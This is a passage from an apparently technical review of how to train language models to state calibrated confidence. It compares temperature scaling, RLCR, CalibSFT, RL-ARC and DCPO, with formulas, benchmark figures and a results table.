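The training text affected accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model started at 92.5%. Training on the dataset's own solutions lowered this to 83.1%. When Xie and colleagues instead trained the model on correct solutions it had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%, probably because these solutions didn't force it to adopt a different style of reasoning.

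In a further test, the model looked up documents for a factual question only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with look-ups only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were near 0 or 1. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always looking them up.

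The training data covered all seven test tasks, so these results don't show whether the repair works on unfamiliar tasks. The method also takes confidence from a token probability, so it doesn't directly correct a confidence score the model writes out.

### Why temperature scaling is not enough

A much cheaper repair is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant $T$, fitted on examples with known answers. For a single confidence $c$, the new value $c'$ satisfies

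$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The ranking of answers by confidence stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

This works well for a model that is too confident but still gives its right answers higher confidence. It can't help a model that states 0.99 for everything. If that model is right 60% of the time, a temperature of about 11 turns every 0.99 into 0.60. ECE falls from 0.39 to zero, but AUROC is still 0.5. Two answers with the same confidence get the same new confidence under any formula that uses nothing else. (Scaling a full set of option scores can change the order between questions slightly, because the scores of the other options also matter.)

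To separate such answers, a method must use information other than the stated number. Fan and colleagues found some of this information in the probabilities of the digits. They replaced the number that the correctness-only model wrote with the average of the numbers it might have written, weighted by probability. On mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 with no further training, while ECE barely changed (0.199 to 0.192). Temperature scaling could then lower the scores overall.

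### Training only learns from the confidences it samples

Even if honest confidence estimates earn the most reward, training can fail to produce them if the model never tries them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested three models on mathematics problems before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% of their responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

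If the model writes confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its expected calibration reward is $u_i$, and the average over all the values it might write is $J$, the push on that value's raw score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "0.95" as its confidence with probability 0.99 and "0.30" with probability 0.01. If the reward is the Brier score, the expected gradient on the logit of "0.30" is 0.004. If the model wrote each number half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. There is also a 92% chance that "0.30" never appears in a group of eight rollouts, in which case the model learns nothing about it from that group.

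RLCR training on Qwen3-8B showed this pattern. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise, and the model still used few distinct confidence values for each question. Training had mainly moved probability between a few common values until the average confidence was about right. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper proposes CalibSFT, a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question and gives each a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). It then selects equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to write the target confidence after every response but learns to imitate the reasoning only from correct ones.

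| Training, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

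CalibSFT helped all five calibration methods in the study, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on other subjects. Used alone, it improved the match between confidence and accuracy more reliably than it improved the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones. On subjects other than mathematics, ECE improved from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC worsened from 0.657 to 0.612.

By contrast, the supervised warm-up used by Damani and colleagues lowered accuracy on other subjects. One possible reason is that they trained on uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, while CalibSFT uses the model's own responses and changes only the confidence.

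### Adding a confidence for the reasoning

RL-ARC keeps the joint reward and tries to lower its cost with a second number. The model states one confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, and another in its answer, $c_a$. The reward is RLCR's reward minus a penalty of

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

The penalty discourages high confidence in an answer combined with low confidence in the reasoning behind it, and high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

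With this penalty, honesty is no longer the best policy. If both weights equal $\lambda$ and the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the best reasoning confidence is $p\,c_a$. Substituting this into the expected reward gives a best answer confidence of

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

For $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 0.7$, this is 0.63. The reward thus favours slight underconfidence, which may help offset the overconfidence that remains in practice. It gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the maximum expected reward still rises with $p$.

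*RL-ARC* reports that its method was at least as accurate as RLCR and had a lower ECE on every model. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.18 under RL-ARC, compared with 54.8% and 0.22 under RLCR. Llama-8B's accuracy was 56.7% under RL-ARC and 52.1% under RLCR, a gain that recovered more than half of the accuracy RLCR had lost relative to correctness-only training.

An ablation on other subjects with Qwen2.5-7B links the better calibration to the penalty on wrong answers. With that penalty alone, ECE was 0.15, versus 0.20 for RLCR. With only the penalty on right answers, ECE was 0.21, but accuracy was 47.5% instead of 46.0%. There are no labels for whether the reasoning is sound, so the reasoning confidence is trained only on whether the final answer is right.

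### Which methods have researchers tried with images?

The studies of DCPO, C2GSPG, CREDO, CalibSFT and RL-ARC used only text, as did Damani and colleagues' classifiers and the supervised repair of Qwen3-4B. *RL-ARC* leaves models that accept images to future work.

Most calibration methods with published results on images train calibration and accuracy together. Xiao and colleagues trained vision-language models with RLCR and VL-Calibration, and Cui and colleagues trained them with RAC. Accuracy rose in both studies, but Xiao and colleagues' tables don't include a model trained only for correctness, so they don't show how the calibration term affected accuracy. *Separating Capability from Confidence* comes closest to testing a separate predictor, with a small classifier that uses the internal states of Qwen3-VL-2B. Like the text classifiers, it was much worse at ranking answers on unfamiliar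 datasets.

DCPO's group target could suit images well. Each group contains answers to one question about one image, so its accuracy falls when a poor image makes the question harder. If a model is right in six of eight rollouts on a clear photograph and three of eight on a foggy version, the group accuracies are 0.75 and 0.375. The confidence reward would then favour lower confidence on the foggy version without needing a measure of image quality. This would work only if the foggy photograph were in the training data and the model could recognise the fog.
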